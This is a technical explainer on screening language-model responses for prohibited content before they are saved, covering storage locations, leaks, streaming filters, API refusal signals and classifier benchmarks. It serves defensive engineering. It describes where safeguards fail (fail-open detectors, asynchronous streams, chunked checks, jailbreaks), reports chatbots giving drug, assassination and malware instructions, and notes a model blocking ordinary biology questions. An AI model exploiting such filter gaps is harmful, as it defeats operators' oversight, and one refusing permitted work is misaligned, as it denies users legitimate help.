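# Filtering language-model outputs for prohibited content before storage

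## What is checked before a response is stored, and why

An output filter is software that examines a language model's response and decides whether to let it through, usually to a user's screen. Most applications that run on language models also save the responses, and an operator can use the same kind of software for a storage check, which a response must pass before it enters a store, meaning any place where it can be durably saved. The check looks for prohibited content, which is material that a law or the operator's written policy forbids anyone to produce or keep. The main classes are weapons instructions, working malware and sexual material involving children. Most published measurements of output filters cover filtering before display rather than before storage, so much of the evidence about storage checks has to be inferred from them.

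Suppose an assistant writes a page of working malware, against its operator's policy. A filter blocks the page before it reaches the screen, and the user sees an apology instead. By then the application has saved the page to the chat history, a cache has kept a copy to reuse if the question is repeated, and the debug log has recorded the whole exchange. Within seconds the database copies itself to a backup, which makes a fourth copy of a response that nobody has read.

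### Where a response can end up

A response can be stored in more than four places. OpenAI's data guide for developers lists several on the provider's side alone. Abuse monitoring logs can hold prompts, responses and classifier results for up to 30 days by default. The Responses API, an interface for generating text, keeps each response for at least 30 days unless the developer turns storage off. Conversations and vector stores (databases that let a model search text by meaning) are kept until somebody deletes them, and the contents of a vector store stay on OpenAI's servers for 30 days after the customer deletes it. Background jobs write their responses to disk for roughly ten minutes. If the model uses a tool on another company's server, that company's retention rules apply to whatever the server receives. The customer's own application also stores data in its chat history, agent memory,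 caches, datasets, logs and backups.

Logs are easy to overlook as a place where prohibited content is stored. AWS's *Create your guardrail* warns that everything its filtering service, Bedrock Guardrails, blocks will appear as plain text in the customer's invocation logs if the customer has turned them on. A filter can therefore keep prohibited text off the user's screen while the log still stores it.

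### What storage adds to the harm of display

A response that is stored, rather than only shown to the user, can reach people whom neither the user nor the operator had in mind. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek open to the internet with no password, "within minutes" of starting to look. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held chat history and backend data. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that an independent researcher gained access to 300 million messages stored by a popular chat app, from more than 25 million users. Today's General Counsel's *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server* describes another leak, which exposed several days of logs from both development and live systems.

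Those three cases are mainly privacy failures, and the reports do not count how many of the exposed responses broke a policy. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a more relevant example. Its "share" button created a public web page for each shared conversation, and search engines indexed more than 370,000 of them. Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot*, reports that one indexed chat told a user how to make a Class A drug and another gave detailed instructions for assassinating Musk, although xAI's terms forbid using Grok for "critically harming human life". Futurism's *Grok a Fine Line*, citing Forbes, adds that Grok also gave steps for coding self-executing malware and building a bomb. Nolan notes that conversations are hard to remove completely once they are online. A check before each share page was created might have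 kept these responses from being published.

Stored text also goes back into models. A chat application typically sends earlier turns with each new message, and an agent may load its saved notes or search a vector store before it answers. A prohibited passage in any of these becomes part of the input to later responses, possibly for a different user if the memory is shared. It is hard to say how often this does real damage.

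Prohibited content in stored responses can also enter training sets later. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) describes developers running classifiers over user logs to select material for fine-tuning and evaluation, so a log can become a dataset some time after anyone last considered its contents. Not all logs can be used this way, since OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer opts in. Large datasets can contain illegal material. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reports that during 2025 Amazon found hundreds of thousands of pieces of suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in data it had gathered to improve its models, and removed them before training. Amazon said none of it was AI-generated, so the case does not show how much contamination comes from saved responses.

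### Content that a law bans and content that a policy bans

For some material the act of keeping it is the offence. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet states that creating, possessing or distributing CSAM is a crime in the UK, AI-generated images included. Text can fall under the criminal law too, which matters more for a language model: since 2015 it has been an offence there to possess any item containing "advice or guidance about abusing children sexually". An operator who hides such a response from the user and keeps it in a log has solved the smaller part of the problem. The same liability hampered the people who build safeguards. Today's Family Lawyer reported that developers could not safety-test their models for this material, because a successful test would create it, and the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* announced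 powers for ministers to designate authorised testers. (Some laws also oblige a provider to preserve or report what it finds, so "never save it" is too simple a rule.)

The law on weapons instructions and malware is less uniform. Whether a text is unlawful depends on the country and often on what its holder intends to do with it, which a filter cannot determine. In practice, operators usually decide what to filter based on their own written policies, such as xAI's terms, and these policies differ. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked, including everyday health and classroom questions that no law forbids.

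According to *Beyond Training* (2026), customers of Google's cloud platform Vertex AI can set the filters for hate speech, dangerous content, harassment and sexually explicit material to any of five thresholds, but they cannot adjust the filter for CSAM. This division follows criminal law only roughly, since the filter for personal information is also fixed. It still suits a storage check, because an operator may reasonably choose how much frank talk about explosives to keep but has no such choice about material that is illegal to hold.

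### A known file and a dual-use answer

The easiest prohibited content to check for is illegal files that investigators already hold. UK police keep a database of CSAM from past investigations, now with millions of unique files, and the UK government says that a scan of a phone takes about 15 seconds to show whether any of them is on it. Software can do this by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from each file, so nobody has to interpret the picture. The same method can catch an old image that a model or a tool passes on, but it misses anything not yet in the database. This is a serious limit for a storage check, because most of what a model generates is new.

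Even file matching involves some discretion, because systems that also look for near-copies need a threshold for how similar two files must be. In the first half of 2025, Amazon filed 380,000 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), all from hash matches in training data. A spokesperson later said that the company deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold" with a high percentage of false positives. Pfefferkorn concludes in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that many of the reports seem not to have involved CSAM.

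In dual-use biology, a harmful answer and a harmless one can share a topic and most of their vocabulary, so a filter has no list to match against. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of the overlap: a live vaccine requires scientists to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) is the developers' own report on a filter that scores responses as the model writes them. For sensitive subjects generally, it separates harmful answers from harmless ones by how specific and usable the instructions are and whether the intent is harmful.

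*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sets out in detail which biology content models should refuse to provide. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 test prompts, and each prompt was included only after three rounds of review and a consensus. The material is sorted into a narrow set that models should refuse to give general users, such as protocols for obtaining dangerous live pathogens; a middle set that verified scientists should be able to get, including general methods of virus engineering; and a broad set of ordinary biology that no model should refuse. The paper still describes the boundary as "a gradient, not a solid line". The middle set is especially difficult for storage, because an answer that is appropriate for the virologist who asked for it can be inappropriate for someone who later opens the shared log. A storage check therefore has to consider who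 can read the store as well as who asked.

Surface wording is a poor guide to whether a response is hazardous. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 pairings of a model with the software that runs it as an agent, and found that refusals depended more on a request's wording than on the underlying biology. Models could refuse a routine task because it contained alarming keywords, yet miss a hazard hidden in a protein structure file. The study measured refusals rather than output filtering, but a filter that relies on keywords should fail in much the same way.

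### What an output filter is not

A model learns to refuse during training, and its refusals are part of the responses it writes. The output filter is separate software that checks each response afterwards, and it may judge a response unsafe even if it contains a refusal. For example, Lenin and colleagues label as unsafe a response that opens by declining and then explains how "it is generally done". A storage check that treated an opening apology as proof of safety would save such responses. About 7% of the responses in their first training set partly refuse and partly comply, but the set was assembled for training, so this figure does not estimate the rate in ordinary traffic.

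Input filtering checks the request. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the service evaluates the prompt first and discards the model's output if the prompt fails. If the prompt passes, the service evaluates the response and replaces any violating response with a preset message. This second check is needed because acceptable requests sometimes get unacceptable answers. Lenin and colleagues give the example of a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer, several paragraphs in, becomes a synthesis route.

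A filter that checks outputs may still base its decisions mostly on the prompt. Lenin and colleagues tested a filter on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, so that only the responses differed. After training on the usual kind of data, the filter classified 13.9% of the pairs correctly, because it had mostly learned to classify the prompt.

Filtering training text happens even earlier, before the model learns from it, and changes what the model can write. François and colleagues call this offline filtering. The same classifier can filter both training text and outputs, although offline filtering leaves time for a larger, slower one.

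### Counting the errors

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) defines a policy as a set *B* of forbidden outputs, and a guard as a computable function *F*(*u*, *w*) that takes a prompt *u* and an output *w* and returns 1 to block or 0 to pass. A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output that the model can produce, and permissive if it passes every permitted one. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, by blocking everything or by blocking nothing, but achieving both is hard.

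A detector, the component that examines the text, usually returns a score, and the filter blocks any response that scores at or above a chosen threshold. Real filters block some permitted responses, called false positives, and let through some prohibited ones, called false negatives. The counts below are invented figures for 100,000 responses checked before storage.

| | Prohibited | Permitted | Total |
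|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 80 | 400 | 480 |
| Saved | 20 | 99,500 | 99,520 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all responses that are prohibited, 100 out of 100,000, or 0.1%. Recall is the share of prohibited responses that the filter blocked, 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of blocked responses that were prohibited, 80 out of 480, or about 17%. The flag rate is the share of all responses that the filter blocked, 480 out of 100,000, or 0.48%. Lowering the threshold would usually catch some of the 20 prohibited responses the filter missed, but it would also add to the 400 permitted responses it blocked.

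The filter's precision is low because prohibited responses are rare; it wrongly blocks only 0.4% of permitted responses. If 10% of responses were prohibited, the same filter would block 8,000 of them along with about 360 permitted ones, for a precision of 96%. Prohibited content tends to be about that common in test sets, or much more common. For example, models should refuse to answer 398 of BioTIER's 542 prompts for general users. Precision on a test set is therefore a poor guide to precision on a live store until somebody has estimated the prevalence there.

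### From word lists to written policies

The simplest output filters are word lists, which block exact matches, and AWS still offers one for profanity or competitors' names. Moderation classifiers replaced the list with a model trained on labelled examples. Google's Perspective API, an early and widely used classifier, scores comments for attributes such as "toxicity" and "threat". François and colleagues recount that early versions rated comments mentioning "Black", "Muslim" or "gay" as more toxic, because identity terms so often appeared in abusive contexts in the training data. Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, is a language model that checks both prompts and responses against a list of risk categories. WildGuard added a separate label for refusals. Anthropic trained its 2025 constitutional classifiers on examples generated from written rules about permitted and restricted content.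 According to BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) from 86% to under 5% in Anthropic's tests, though one participant in a public challenge still found a jailbreak that worked on all eight test questions. Written rule sets have since grown long, and the one behind HaloGuard 2.0 has 46 policies and 2,940 subcategories. Some newer filters, including GPT-OSS-Safeguard and Shieldstral, take the operator's own policy as an input each time they judge a response, so the operator can change a rule without retraining the filter.

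## The path from generation to storage

A detector can keep a response out of storage only if it finishes before the application writes anything. The application must therefore hold the response in memory, normalise the text, run the detectors, decide whether to store the response, and then write or divert it, in that order. The reasons for some of these steps are based on how databases and web applications generally behave, rather than on published guidance about output filters.

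### The steps in order

In pseudocode, the check looks like this:

```
save_response(request, response, store, attempts_left):
    parts = every part of the response, held in memory
    if the provider already blocked the response:
        verdict = BLOCK
    else:
        verdict = run_detectors(request, normalise(parts))
                  # PASS, BLOCK or NO_VERDICT
    outcome = decide(verdict, policy, store, attempts_left)

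    STORE:       write parts to the store
    REDACT:      cut the prohibited passage, check the remainder again
    QUARANTINE:  write parts to the encrypted review store
    DISCARD:     drop parts
    REROUTE:     ask another model, then call save_response
                 on its answer with attempts_left - 1

    unless the outcome is STORE: write a block record
```

Holding responses takes little memory, since ten thousand responses of ten kilobytes each take up about 100 megabytes. Collecting everything in a response is harder, because it can include images, files and tool calls as well as text. Cloudflare's AI Gateway, for example, is a service that passes requests between an application and model providers. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, its guardrails evaluate the web address of a generated image as text but never fetch the image. When a model acting as an agent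 calls a tool that writes a file, the application runs the tool partway through the turn, so the file is on disk before there is a finished response to check. The operator also needs a check that runs before the file is written.

Normalising means converting the text to one standard form before the detectors run. In an example from Microsoft's *Content filtering*, preparing an email for JSON, a common data format, turns the accented letter in a name into a six-character code. A word list that contains only one of the two spellings will miss the other. Normalising also loses information, so the application should run the detectors on the normalised copy and save the original. It can hash the original at this point and check the hash again just before writing, to detect any later change that could put text in the store that no detector had scored.

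The decision depends on both the scores and who can read the store, so `decide` takes the store as an input.

### What can happen to a response

Most responses pass, and the application stores them unchanged. For the rest, the operator has four options.

Redaction removes the prohibited passage and saves what remains. It works best where the passage has a clear start and end, as a phone number does. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* lists a "redacted" flag for personal information and none for hate, violence, sexual content or self-harm. Redaction is poorly suited to a synthesis route, because a knowledgeable reader may be able to work out a missing step from the steps around it.

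Quarantine means moving the response to a separate, encrypted and access-restricted store for a reviewer to check. This preserves evidence and lets the operator correct a false positive, but keeping CSAM may be unlawful unless a reporting law requires it. Discarding the response avoids that problem, but a wrongly blocked response can't be recovered. In either case, the application writes a block record, a log entry showing that it blocked a response.

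The operator can also reroute the request to another model and check the new answer from the start. Anthropic's API can do this automatically after one of its classifiers blocks a request. The program needs a limit on attempts, or it will keep rerouting a request that every model declines.

Vendors use their own names for these outcomes, and some are misleading. MLflow, an open-source platform for managing machine-learning systems, calls redaction "sanitize". Cloudflare lets customers set each category of harm to ignore, flag or block, but a flagged response still goes through. An operator who used the flag setting for a storage check would identify prohibited content but still store it.

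### Checking before the write and after it

Some applications save responses first and scan them afterwards, deleting whatever the scan flags, so that a slow detector never delays a write. In the two seconds a scan might take, the database will probably copy the response to its replicas, the live duplicates that take over if the main machine fails. It may also publish the response on a change feed, a running list of insertions and edits to which other programs subscribe. A search index, an analytics table and an agent's memory could all have copied it from there before the scan finishes. A backup that runs during those two seconds will keep the response until the backup expires, perhaps weeks later.

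Deleting the original entry clears the replicas quickly. Programs that subscribe to the change feed also receive a deletion notice, but each has to act on it, and one that has already summarized the response may hold nothing that matches the deleted entry. Some feeds repeat the old contents in the deletion notice. Backups are even harder to clear, since operators usually cannot remove one record without rebuilding the whole file. Even a successful deletion can take a while, as it does with OpenAI's vector stores.

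If responses are checked before they are written to storage, a server crash can lose the response being held, and a user who reloads the page too early will find the last answer missing. An operator who cannot accept this can write every response to quarantine first and release it to the ordinary stores once it passes. Unchecked text then reaches a disk, but only one, which no other program reads. This seems a reasonable compromise for malware, but it may not be good enough for material that is illegal to possess.

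Scanning after the write is still the only way to deal with responses already in the store, for instance when the operator gets a better detector.

### Text that arrives in pieces

In most chat applications, the provider streams the response, sending the text piece by piece while the model is still generating it. A filter can check each piece before it is sent or afterwards. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes both modes for Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI models, and AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes them for Amazon Bedrock, which hosts models from several companies.

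| Service and mode | When text reaches the application | What the vendor guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI, default | In chunks, after the filter has checked each one | The filter fully checks content before returning it |
| Azure OpenAI, Asynchronous Filter | At once | A violation signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text |
| Bedrock, synchronous (default) | In chunks, after the scan | The guardrail scans every chunk before sending it |
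| Bedrock, asynchronous | At once | The guardrail blocks later chunks once it finds a violation; it cannot mask sensitive information |

A thousand characters is roughly 160 words of English, enough for a short recipe. Microsoft suggests the asynchronous mode only for customers who can redact text that a user has already seen. It once limited the mode to approved customers but has since opened it to all. AWS gives no comparable figure for how far a response can continue before Bedrock stops it.

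Asynchronous filtering exists because users dislike waiting for a response. They rarely have to wait for it to be saved, so an application can show text as it arrives and save it only after a full check has finished. If that check blocks the response, the application removes the text from the screen and puts a placeholder in the history so that the conversation still makes sense. The fast modes are therefore compatible with a strict storage check, as long as the application does not save each piece as it arrives.

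All four guarantees concern pieces of text, and the pieces can be very small. According to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), agents on Bedrock check their output every 50 characters by default, which is eight or nine words. A filter can miss weapons instructions that run across dozens of these pieces if each piece contains only ordinary chemistry, as in the answer about pesticides that gradually becomes a synthesis route. It can also flag a phrase that looks alarming until the next sentence shows that it belongs to a safety warning.

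Filters reduce the problem by giving the detector some of the earlier text along with each new piece. The sample settings in NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* use chunks of 200 tokens (words or parts of words) with 50 tokens of context. In one of Microsoft's sample streams, the second verdict covers the response from its beginning, so the filter apparently rechecks earlier text, at least in a response of about 500 characters. Neither example includes an answer several pages long. The completed response needs its own check before the application saves it.

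*Handle streaming output guardrails for client-side decisions*, from the gateway company Portkey, describes a service that collects the full response once the stream ends, runs the checks and sends the results as one extra chunk. Portkey takes no action on a violation, so the developer must write code that waits for the extra chunk and acts on it. Cloudflare's gateway has two addresses that an application can call. One delivers the whole stream and only logs the verdict, while the other holds the full response, evaluates it and returns it in one piece.

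An application that receives text through an asynchronously filtered stream should wait until the stream closes before saving it. In Microsoft's sample of such a stream that passes the filter, the model's finish signal arrives before the filter's last result, so an application that saved on that signal would save text the filter was still checking.

A check on a finished response may still examine it in pieces. Cloudflare's guardrails, for example, split long prompts and responses into chunks and evaluate each one separately. An operator who relies on a final check needs to know how much text the detector processes at once.

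### A blocked response from the Claude API

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes what a developer receives when a classifier blocks a response from a recent Claude model. The reply has the web status code 200, which means the request succeeded, rather than an error code of 400 or above. Its `stop_reason` field is set to `refusal`, and its `stop_details` object gives the policy area, such as `cyber` or `bio`, and a short explanation. The content is empty if the classifier acted before the model produced anything. If it acted partway through, the reply may contain the text up to that point, which Anthropic tells developers to discard.

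A save routine that looks only at the status code will keep the fragment:

```
# wrong: saves the partial text of a blocked response
if status == 200:
    save(content)

# better
if status == 200 and stop_reason != "refusal":
    check_then_save(content)
```

Error handling will not catch these blocks either, because they do not raise errors. Anthropic warns that monitoring based on error rates misses them, and advises developers to count them separately.

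It is unclear how much prohibited content a typical fragment contains. The example in Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* contains only a one-word greeting, and a classifier may well stop a response before it includes anything prohibited. Still, a classifier has already flagged these responses as suspicious, so a store of fragments would probably hold more prohibited content than a random sample of traffic.

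Streaming makes it easier to save a fragment of a blocked response by accident. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains that `stop_reason` is empty when a stream opens and its value arrives only in a later event. An application that writes each piece to the chat history on arrival stores the fragment before it receives the signal that the response was blocked.

Developers should test `stop_reason` rather than the policy category, because the category can be empty even when the classifier has blocked the response. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, the code has to check both `stop_reason` and `stop_details`, because a refused turn can have the ordinary stop reason `end_turn` and be marked as a refusal only in `stop_details`.

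The storage check also needs to handle two kinds of response that have an ordinary stop reason. When the model itself declines, the refusal arrives as normal text, and the check should treat it like any other response. A response can also reach its length limit. Anthropic publishes sample code that asks the model to continue and joins up to three partial responses into one. The application should run the check on the joined text, since that is what the store will receive.

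After a block, Anthropic requires developers to reset the conversation by removing or rephrasing the turn that triggered the refusal, or by clearing the history. Otherwise, the refusals continue. This requirement concerns what the application sends to the model next, but it also affects storage. If the application deletes the turn from its working list but leaves it in the database, the turn returns the next time the application rebuilds the conversation from there.

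Automatic rerouting complicates the rule about discarding partial text. If a classifier stops a streamed response halfway and the API passes the request to a second model, that model continues from the text already written. The finished response ends with an ordinary stop reason, so it can look as though no classifier intervened. A marker in the content shows where the second model's output begins, and Anthropic tells developers to keep the text on both sides of it when they send the conversation back. Without streaming, the API leaves out the partial text and the second model starts afresh. A storage check should look for the marker and run the detectors on the whole text, whatever the stop reason.

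Other services report blocks differently. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a blocked prompt produces an error with code 400, while a blocked response arrives with code 200 and a finish reason of `content_filter`. If the application requested three alternative responses, the filter may block one and pass the other two in the same successful reply. MLflow's gateway returns code 400 when a guardrail blocks. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool, relabels a Claude refusal as `content_filter`, according to the institute's *Fallbacks*. An application that uses several providers should translate all of these signals into one internal value as soon as a reply arrives, so that the save routine only has to check that value.

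### When a detector does not run

Detectors time out, crash and reach their rate limits. A system that carries on without a verdict fails open, and one that blocks whatever it could not check fails closed. Azure OpenAI fails open. If the filter is down or too slow, Microsoft's service completes the request without filtering, and the finish reason looks normal. The only sign is an error message inside an object called `content_filter_results`. (An older copy of the documentation gives the name without the final "s", so code written from it could miss the error.)

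OpenAI's guardrails library continues by default when a check cannot run and reports that the check found no violation, so a developer cannot tell a clean response from an unchecked one. A stricter mode raises an error instead. When a check cannot run in Cloudflare's gateway, the gateway blocks the content if the customer has set any category to block, and lets it through if categories are set only to flag.

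Suppose an application produces a million responses a day, 0.1% of them prohibited, and its detector times out once in every thousand calls. Failing open stores 1,000 unchecked responses a day, of which one on average is prohibited. Failing closed keeps that one out of storage but also loses 999 permitted responses. This calculation, which seems to favor failing open, assumes that timeouts are random and brief. Cloudflare notes that longer texts take longer to evaluate, so detailed answers would go unchecked more often. A one-hour outage would let through about 42,000 responses, about 42 of them prohibited.

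When the detector is down, a storage check can usually avoid choosing between passing and blocking a response, because a save can be delayed more easily than a reply to a waiting user. The application holds the response, retries the detector after a minute, and quarantines the response if the detector is still down. The pseudocode has a separate value for "no verdict" because, if the program recorded a timeout as a pass, nobody could later find the responses that need to be checked again.

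### Retries, traces and saved memory

Retries can store the same response twice. If a save succeeds but the application receives no confirmation, it sends the request again. If a reviewer later deletes one copy, the other remains. The usual remedy is to give each response a unique identifier and have the database reject a second write with the same identifier.

Retrying the model call creates a different problem, because each new call can produce different text and a verdict on one attempt doesn't apply to the next. Guardrails AI's *LLM Error Handling and Retries* describes a library that automatically repeats failed model calls, waiting up to 60 seconds between attempts. Anthropic adds that retry handlers and background workers often lack the safeguards the developer set up on the main path, and that one turn can produce several refusals when an agent uses subagents. The simplest protection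 is to let only one function in the application write to the store, and to put the check inside it.

Tracing tools are harder to bring under that rule. Developers use them to record what passes between an application and a model, and many copy the text as soon as it arrives, before any storage check. According to Cloudflare's *Set up Guardrails*, the gateway logs all requests. Bedrock's invocation logs hold blocked content in plain text. Error messages can also leak prohibited content. In MLflow's sample of a blocked request, the explanation repeats the email address that triggered the guardrail, so an application that logs its errors would save the address. An operator can set the tracing tool to record only identifiers, timings and verdicts, or can place it after the check. Either choice makes debugging harder, which is probably why so many systems log everything.

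Prohibited text that gets into a store can cause problems long afterwards. OpenAI advises users of its library to add messages to the conversation history only after they pass the guardrails, because the application will otherwise resend a blocked message with every later turn. Stored text can also affect other conversations. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the safety checks on those models cover everything the model reads, including memory, files, search results and material from connected services. The checks can therefore block a harmless question because of a note that an agent saved a month earlier.

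Checking text when it is saved prevents only some of these blocks, because the operator and the provider may prohibit different content. A note on routine virology could pass the operator's check and still trigger Anthropic's classifier every time an agent loads it. When blocks appear for no visible reason, the developer should look at what the application loaded along with the request.

An application can keep a record of a block without storing the text. After a conversation falls back to another model, Anthropic's API sends later requests in that conversation straight to that model for about an hour. To do this, it stores a hash of the conversation so far and the model's name, but none of the messages.

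### Live traffic and batch jobs

Cloudflare estimates that its guardrails typically add about 500 milliseconds to each request. Users of a live chat would notice that delay before the first word appears, and several such checks in a row would annoy them. The delay hardly matters in a batch job, where nobody is waiting for each response. If a developer generates a million synthetic examples to train a model, checking them one after another would take nearly six days, but with 100 checks running in parallel, it would take about 83 minutes. The developer still pays for the computing, and that cost becomes the main limit on how thorough the checks can be.

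A batch job can also use stricter rules than live traffic. It can fail closed with little disruption, because the program can retry an unchecked item the next day. It can also check each example in full and compare examples with one another before releasing any. Until then, the examples stay in a separate store, and the operator should restrict access to that store as it would to a quarantine.

Software development falls between the two. AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* contrasts continuous scanning, which evaluates code while the model is generating it, with a "pre-commit hook" model, named after a check that programmers run before they save a change to a shared code repository. The second model is effectively a storage check. It works well for malware because half a function rarely shows what the finished program will do.

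Batch jobs can also mishandle refusals from the Claude API. When a classifier blocks a request in a batch, the result type is still `succeeded`, so a script has to read the stop reason or `stop_details` to detect the refusal. A script that saves every successful item would add empty answers and fragments to the training set. Automatic rerouting is unavailable in batches, so the developer has to collect the refused items and resubmit them to another model.

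If the developer discards every blocked output, the dataset also loses harmless text that the filter blocked by mistake. These mistakes tend to cluster in subjects such as biology and security, so a model trained on the remaining data would learn from fewer ordinary examples in those subjects.

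## How detectors recognise prohibited content

Some detectors compare a response with material that people have already collected. Others have learned from labelled examples, or apply a written policy to each response. A harmless text of the kind manufacturers print on safety data sheets shows how differently they behave:

> Household bleach (sodium hypochlorite, 5%). Causes serious eye damage. Do not mix with acids, as this releases toxic chlorine gas. If someone inhales the gas, move them to fresh air and call the emergency number below.

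A sensible policy would allow this paragraph, but several common detectors could flag it. The verdicts below are inferences from how each detector works, not test results.

### Hashes of known files

An exact hash such as SHA-256 reduces any file to a 256-bit code, and changing one character of the file gives a completely different code. Looking up the code in a list of known illegal files takes a tiny fraction of a second. Two different files almost never share a code, so a false match usually means somebody put the wrong file on the list.

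Perceptual hashes give similar codes to pictures that look alike. PDQ, Meta's open-source version, reduces a picture to 256 bits that record its coarse pattern of light and dark. Resizing the picture changes only a few bits, while two unrelated pictures differ in about half of them. PDQ's similarity threshold is the largest number of differing bits that still counts as a match.

Hash matching cannot catch newly generated text. Suppose a model has only two reasonable choices for each word of a 100-word answer. It could then write 2^100 versions, or about 1.3 × 10^30, each with its own exact hash, and a list could hold only a tiny fraction of them. Some text hashes tolerate small differences by comparing short runs of words, but a newly written answer shares few such runs with any document on the list.

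An operator can still keep the hash of each blocked response, so that a second attempt to save the identical text fails at once. The bleach paragraph would pass this check unless somebody had already listed the hash of that exact text.

### Word lists, patterns and signature rules

A word-list detector searches normalised text for listed words and returns each match with its position. A regular-expression detector does the same for patterns, such as digits arranged like a phone number. Both run in well under a millisecond, and they work well for redaction because they report exact positions.

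A term list and a pattern matcher would probably both flag the bleach paragraph. A list of weapons terms might include "chlorine gas", and a pattern for personal information would match the emergency number, even though it is a company's public line. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that fixed rules work well on clear-cut cases but can work poorly on satire, coded language and fine distinctions in a policy.

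Harmful text may contain no suspicious words, so *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) measures harm with OpenAI's Moderation API. This classifier scores text from 0 to 1 in 13 categories, and the paper uses the highest score.

Signature rules detect malicious code by matching patterns. In YARA, a widely used format, a rule lists several strings or byte sequences and sets a condition, for example that a file must contain at least two of them. The detector returns the names of the rules that matched, which can help a reviewer identify known malware that the file resembles. Analysts write these rules from samples they have studied, so a newly written program may not match any rule. Many rules also describe compiled programs, whereas language models usually write source code. A tutorial that quotes a malicious string can trigger a rule by mistake. The bleach paragraph would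 pass because it contains no code.

### How a written policy becomes a score

A fine-tuned classifier is a language model that developers have trained further on labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier never receives the policy and has to infer it from the examples. If the examples leave out a rule or an exception, the classifier is unlikely to learn it.

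The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Qwen Team turned a policy into training data for one such family of classifiers. The team divided nine broad categories into finer ones, collected a few sample requests for each, and had language models generate more, using keywords to vary the vocabulary. They also generated pairs with similar wording, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifier would not treat "make" as a sign of danger.

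Unsafe responses were harder to obtain because models with safety training rarely write them, so the team used a base model, which has had no such training. Several Qwen models then voted on each label. To find borderline cases, the team split the data in half and trained a strict and a lenient classifier on each half. When the two disagreed about an example from the other half, the team labelled it "controversial". Translation added 15 languages, and the finished set had 1.19 million examples, 59% of them responses. By comparison, *TRACE* (2026) gives 13,997 examples for the first Llama Guard, from 2023.

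The bomb and cake pair would do little to help a classifier judge the bleach paragraph, because a cake recipe shares few words with a chemical weapon recipe. A classifier for chemistry needs closer pairs, such as a warning about a gas and instructions for misusing it.

A narrow classifier can need far less data. Google fine-tuned a small model to detect hate speech using 200 labelled comments and reported an F1 score of 0.80, which rose to 0.84 with 800. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and is high only if both are high.

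Labels written by models also contain errors. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier trained partly on labels from a jury of language models. The jury agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 83% of 4,274 responses. Some of the disagreements may have been human mistakes, but a classifier trained on the jury's labels will learn some of the jury's mistakes.

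Once trained, a classifier can produce its score in two ways. Iris Content Guard adds a small classification layer, called a head, to the language model. The model converts the conversation into a list of numbers *h*, and the head gives each category *c* a weighted sum of those numbers, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1:

```
score_c = 1 / (1 + exp(-(w_c · h + b_c)))
```

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. By default, Iris Content Guard flags a response if any of its 14 category scores is at least 0.5.

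Llama Guard and the standard version of Qwen3Guard instead write their verdict as text. Software can still recover a score from the probabilities that the model gave to the possible verdicts:

```
score = p(unsafe) / (p(unsafe) + p(safe))
```

If the model gave "unsafe" a probability of 0.12 and "safe" 0.48, the score would be 0.2.

Llama Guard 4 might flag the bleach paragraph, though probably not as a weapon. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, its weapons category covers responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" the creation of chemical weapons, which a warning does not do. The line about fresh air could fall under another category, specialised medical advice. Llama Guard lists the categories it finds, so an operator checking only for weapons can ignore the others. The paragraph should pass Qwen3Guard, whose closest category concerns detailed instructions for violence.

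### Test results for Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard

Llama Guard 4 came out in April 2025 with 12 billion parameters, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* calls it the company's latest safeguard model. Qwen3Guard followed later that year in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Both are still standard points of comparison: *PGuard* (2026), from November, tests a new detector against them. (PGuard takes its signal from inside the model that writes the response, rather than running a separate classifier.)

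The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, for classifying responses. It includes an outside comparison from *RealGuard* (2026). A dash means the testers did not report a figure.

| Tester and material | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard 8B | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, in-house, English | 61 | – | – |
| Meta, in-house, seven other languages | 51 | – | – |
| Qwen Team, seven English sets | 67.5 | 83.9 | – |
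| Qwen Team, four Chinese sets | 56.5 | 87.1 | – |
| Qwen Team, one set in 17 languages | 53.4 | 77.6 | – |
| *RealGuard*, public sets, weighted by size | 64.4 | 81.3 | – |
| Ovalle and colleagues, in-house, English | – | 73.9 | 67.9 |

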